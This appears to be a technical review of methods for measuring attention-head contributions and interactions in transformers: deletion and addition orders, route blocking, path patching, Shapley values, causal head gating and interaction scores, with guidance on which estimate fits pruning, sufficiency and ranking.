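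Deleting heads from late to early has the same bias, because the later circuit heads that read a head's output are already gone when that head is deleted. If the set contains every head in N, deletion and addition pass through the same combinations of heads in opposite orders, so the second procedure adds no information. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the combinations differ because the heads outside the circuit stay on during deletion and off during addition. Comparing the two scores when the same circuit heads are on therefore measures what the outside heads contribute at that stage.

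The two measurements disagreed on syllogisms whose premises contradicted common knowledge, such as "All people are blond". Deleting the circuit lowered the model's score on these, as it did when the terms were letters, but adding the whole circuit to a model with no other heads restored the normal score only for the letters. Kim and colleagues suspect that other heads, which encode beliefs about the world, are involved. To find them, one could switch on half of the heads outside the circuit, check whether the score recovers, and keep halving whichever group contains the heads responsible. If a single head is responsible, about nine runs are enough to find it among GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads. If several heads must act together, the search can fail because a split may separate them.

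Adding heads in only one order can also make a head seem to depend on the earlier ones without testing whether it does. Rai and Ganguly added their six heads one at a time and measured the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind. Adding L1H3 in fifth place raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, a larger gain than any of the three before it. They conclude that L1H3 works only when the four earlier heads are in place. But removing L1H3 alone also causes one of the two largest losses for any single head, and adding it in second place might have raised the AUC as much. Running the model with L1H3 alone, and then with only L0H1 and L1H3, would help to show whether L1H3 depends on the earlier heads or is simply important.

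*Characterize Then Distill* deletes sets of increasing size and also transplants the same sets into another patient's note. One of its tasks is the choice between a diagnosis code and a similar code mentioned earlier. These are the median shares of the model's preference that each set destroyed or restored:

| Heads in the set | Destroyed by deletion | Restored by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
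| 8 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The working model relies on the top three heads, but transplanting them alone restores almost nothing. With five more heads, the two shares are nearly equal. This suggests that the first three depend on something the other five provide, although the five may also contribute a lot by themselves. Transplanting the five without the first three would distinguish between these explanations.

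### Blocking one route

Once a pair looks dependent, the next step is to find the connection. To test whether a later head b uses the write of an earlier head a:

1. Run the intact model and save a's write.
2. Run it again, but subtract a's write from the stream that b uses to compute its keys. Let b's queries and values, and every other component, read the full stream.
3. Record how far the metric falls.
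4. Repeat the test for b's queries and then for its values.

In the invented model, blocking the route from p to i's keys causes a loss of 3.5, and blocking the other two causes none. Removing p also causes a loss of 3.5, so this route accounts for p's whole remove estimate. If blocking a route causes a smaller loss than removing the head, the rest of the head's effect reaches the output in some other way. However, the losses from blocking separate routes need not add up to the loss from removing the head. If b's queries and keys both contain a's write, part of the attention score depends on the write being in both, so blocking either route removes that part.

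The subtraction removes only the direct connection, so what a writes may still reach b through components in between. Path patching controls for this by holding the other components at their stored outputs, so that only the chosen connection changes. Kim and colleagues used it to find what feeds head 10 in layer 11, which suppresses the repeated term of the syllogism. They found four strong sources in layers 5 to 7 and identified them as induction heads from their attention patterns.

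Rai and Ganguly measured eleven connections by how far restoring an early head moved a later head's output. Restoring L0H1 moved each of the four later heads by 1.19 to 1.45, and restoring L0H2 moved them by 0.85 to 0.90. These measurements show that the later heads respond, but they are not enough to show that a route matters, because part of the response may have no effect on the classification. They also include influence that passes through the layers in between.

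One can also block what a head attends to, rather than what another head writes. In *Characterize Then Distill*, head L30H11 attends to earlier mentions of the similar diagnosis code. Blocking that attention removed the head's whole effect on the decision, while blocking its attention to comparable text elsewhere removed none. This test shows where the head gets its information but not which earlier head put it there. Editing the earlier mention out of the model's reasoning weakened the model's preference for the code it chose. The effect did not detectably depend on whether filler text or another code replaced the mention, so it is unclear whether L30H11 uses the code's identity at all.

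GPT-2 small has 9,504 ways to pair an earlier head with a later one, and testing three routes for each pair would take 28,512 runs. Route tests are therefore most useful after tests that need less compute have narrowed the search.

### Averaging over all orders

Because a head's contribution depends on the order, one response is to average over all of them. The Shapley value introduced earlier is this average. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) gives the standard formula, which it applies to the inputs of a classifier. For a model with n heads it becomes

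φ(a) = (1/n!) Σ [F(heads before a, plus a) − F(heads before a)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders. The bracket equals E(a) in orders where a comes first and R(a) in orders where it comes last. The Shapley value also includes every position in between.

The terms I(a) and I(ab) defined earlier show why this value is exactly halfway between the two estimates when heads interact only in pairs:

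1. Extraction leaves only a on, so E(a) = I(a).
2. Removal eliminates every term that includes a, so R(a) = I(a) + Σ I(ab), where the sum runs over all other heads b.
3. In any order, I(ab) enters the score when the second of the two heads comes on. Head a is second in exactly half of the orders, so φ(a) = I(a) + ½ Σ I(ab).
4. This equals ½ [E(a) + R(a)].

The equality can fail when three or more heads interact. A three-head term enters only when the last of the three is turned on, so the Shapley value gives each head a third of it, whereas the mean of R and E includes half. Take the earlier example in which any one of three heads scores 1, any two score 3, and all three score 4. Each head has R = E = 1, but its Shapley value is 4/3, because three identical heads must share a total of 4 equally. Treating all the heads other than a as a single unit leaves only two players, so the mean of R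 and E is always the exact Shapley value.

The average hides the information needed to tell heads apart. Each head in the Add, AND and OR models has a Shapley value of 2:

| | Remove | Extract | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AND | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| OR | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Either alone, but not both | −4 | 4 | 0 |

In the last row, turning on a head always changes the score by 4, but each head's Shapley value is zero because the increases and decreases cancel. Shapley values are useful for dividing a total into shares, but they cannot replace the two estimates used to calculate them.

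They also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of heads, which is practical for six heads but not for 144. Sampling 100 random orders in GPT-2 small takes about 14,300 runs. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a pairwise approximation to score all 704 heads of TinyLlama on school mathematics problems, and finds the highest values in layers 8 to 16. If only pairs interact, one removal and one extraction per head give the same values without testing any pairs. Comparing the two calculations on a few heads would therefore check the approximation with little computation, since a difference would reveal interactions among larger groups.

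### Learning which heads to keep

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, search for useful combinations of heads by gradient descent. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then adjust all the gates together so that the model predicts the right text as well as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. They fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to keep heads on and once with a slight pressure to turn them off:

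| Type of head | Gate under pressure to keep | Gate under pressure to turn off |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high |
| Interfering | low | low |
| Irrelevant | high | low |

Repeating the procedure with different random seeds can reveal redundancy. In the AND model, turning either head off destroys the result, so every fit should keep both. In the OR model, one head is enough, and the fit that favours turning heads off can keep either. A head that is facilitating in some fits and irrelevant in others may therefore have a substitute.

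Nam and colleagues ran ten fits for each of three tasks in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Across all the tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit, but few were in every fit. On the syntax task, 68% to 73% of heads in each model were facilitating in at least one fit, and at most 1.5% were in all ten. The results for mathematics were more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating in all ten fits.

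They conclude that the models contain several sufficient sub-circuits with little overlap, and that the same head can help or interfere depending on which other heads are on. The evidence fits this conclusion, but the contrast between "at least one fit" and "every fit" also grows with the number of fits. Some of the variation could also be noise in the fitting. Deleting two heads that seem to replace each other, both separately and together, would test the conclusion directly.

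Gating takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters, and needs no paired prompts. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that gating does not explain what a head computes, so they recommend using it to find heads for more specific tests.

### Scoring the interactions themselves

MacLeod and colleagues propose scoring the interaction separately instead of dividing a shared effect between heads. They argue that anyone who scores components one at a time assumes the interactions are zero. In the invented three-head model, separate scoring would give 0.5 for i, 1 for c, and 3.5 for the pair of p and i.

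Their method replaces a component's input with random draws from the data and averages the results, so the reference is typical behaviour instead of a missing write. Suppose the output is x times y, where x and y vary independently and both average 1. On a particular prompt, x is 3 and y is 2, so the output is 6:

- The average output is 1.
- The unusual value of x adds 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 when y is average.
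- The unusual value of y adds 1 × 2 − 1 = 1 when x is average.
- The interaction is what remains: 6 − 1 − 2 − 1 = 2.

If the draws are independent, this is the four-score formula for the gap, except that averages replace the runs with heads off. If x and y vary together in the data, the method also subtracts their covariance, so the interaction score measures only what is unusual about the combination on this prompt. The definition extends to groups of any size, but the number of terms grows quickly. MacLeod and colleagues consider the pair terms practical to compute.

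One proposed use of these scores is to monitor AI systems. If two components begin to interact in a way they never did on well-supervised data, the model may be doing something new, even if each component's separate score has barely changed. The article reports no experiment that tests this proposal.

### Which estimate to use

The right estimate depends on what the researcher wants to do with the result:

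| Purpose | Main measurement | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | remove estimate for the whole set to be deleted | adding up single losses |
| Claiming that a circuit suffices | extract estimate for the whole circuit, with recomputed writes | leaving out the score with no heads |
| Finding upstream heads | remove estimate, followed by route tests | extracting one head at a time |
| Ranking heads | both estimates for every head | combining them into one number too early |

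Deleting many heads changes how much the remaining ones matter, so a pruning procedure should either remeasure the losses as it goes or model the interactions between heads. *ProxySPEX* (2025) models the interactions by estimating how combinations of heads affect the output. On history questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its pruned models were more accurate than those from a method that scores each head only separately. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the estimated effects in deeper layers than in earlier ones. Heads in the same layer cannot receive each other's outputs, so their interactions must arise in later components, the final rescaling or the metric.

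**Sufficiency.** A high circuit score also needs to be compared with the scores of other sets of the same size. The six-head circuit of Rai and Ganguly reached an AUC of 0.953, but so did 8 of 200 random six-head sets, so the circuit is better than most sets but not unique. The results also don't include the AUC with all 16 heads off, so they don't show how much of the 0.953 the six heads contribute.

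An upstream head such as p, whose output affects the result only through later heads, has a large remove estimate and an extract estimate near zero, which makes it a good candidate for a route test. A head with a small remove estimate may also be upstream, because another head may compensate when it is removed, so the removal is worth repeating with likely substitutes turned off.

Removing heads and patching them can rank different heads first. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that learns from the labelled rows of a table and predicts the missing label of a new row. The attention they studied has 18 layers with three heads each. When the label was a × b + c, removing head 2 in layer 0 had the largest effect (0.076 standard deviations), about five times the next largest. Patching restored the most when applied to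 head 2 in layer 6 or head 0 in layer 13 (0.228 each).

The two tests picked out different heads. Gupta and colleagues describe them as one head that is most necessary in one layer and most restorable in another, but heads in different layers are separate components even if they share a number. Removal identifies the head whose loss most harms the working model, while patching identifies the head whose normal output does most to repair a run on altered data. On a second task, the largest deletion effect was in layer 16 (0.074), and the effect of deleting head 2 in layer 0 was nearly as large (0.066). Both tasks are synthetic, so they cannot show how often the rankings disagree.

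Modelling interactions may not be worth the extra evaluations if the aim is only to find a few important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) scores heads separately to find the five that matter most for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. With 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads, its method did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations across 96 heads. However, ProxySPEX was given only a tenth of its original number of evaluations, and the comparison tested only how well each method found important heads, not how well it predicted the effects of deleting larger groups.

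For any of these purposes, a report should give the four scores F(N), F(N without A), F(A) and F(no heads), not just their differences. Readers can then calculate both estimates and the gap between them, and see whether a score is near its limit. The report should also show the results of joint deletions alongside the single losses, and give the order in which heads were added to each growing set. During each joint run, the code should confirm that every head in the deleted set is off.
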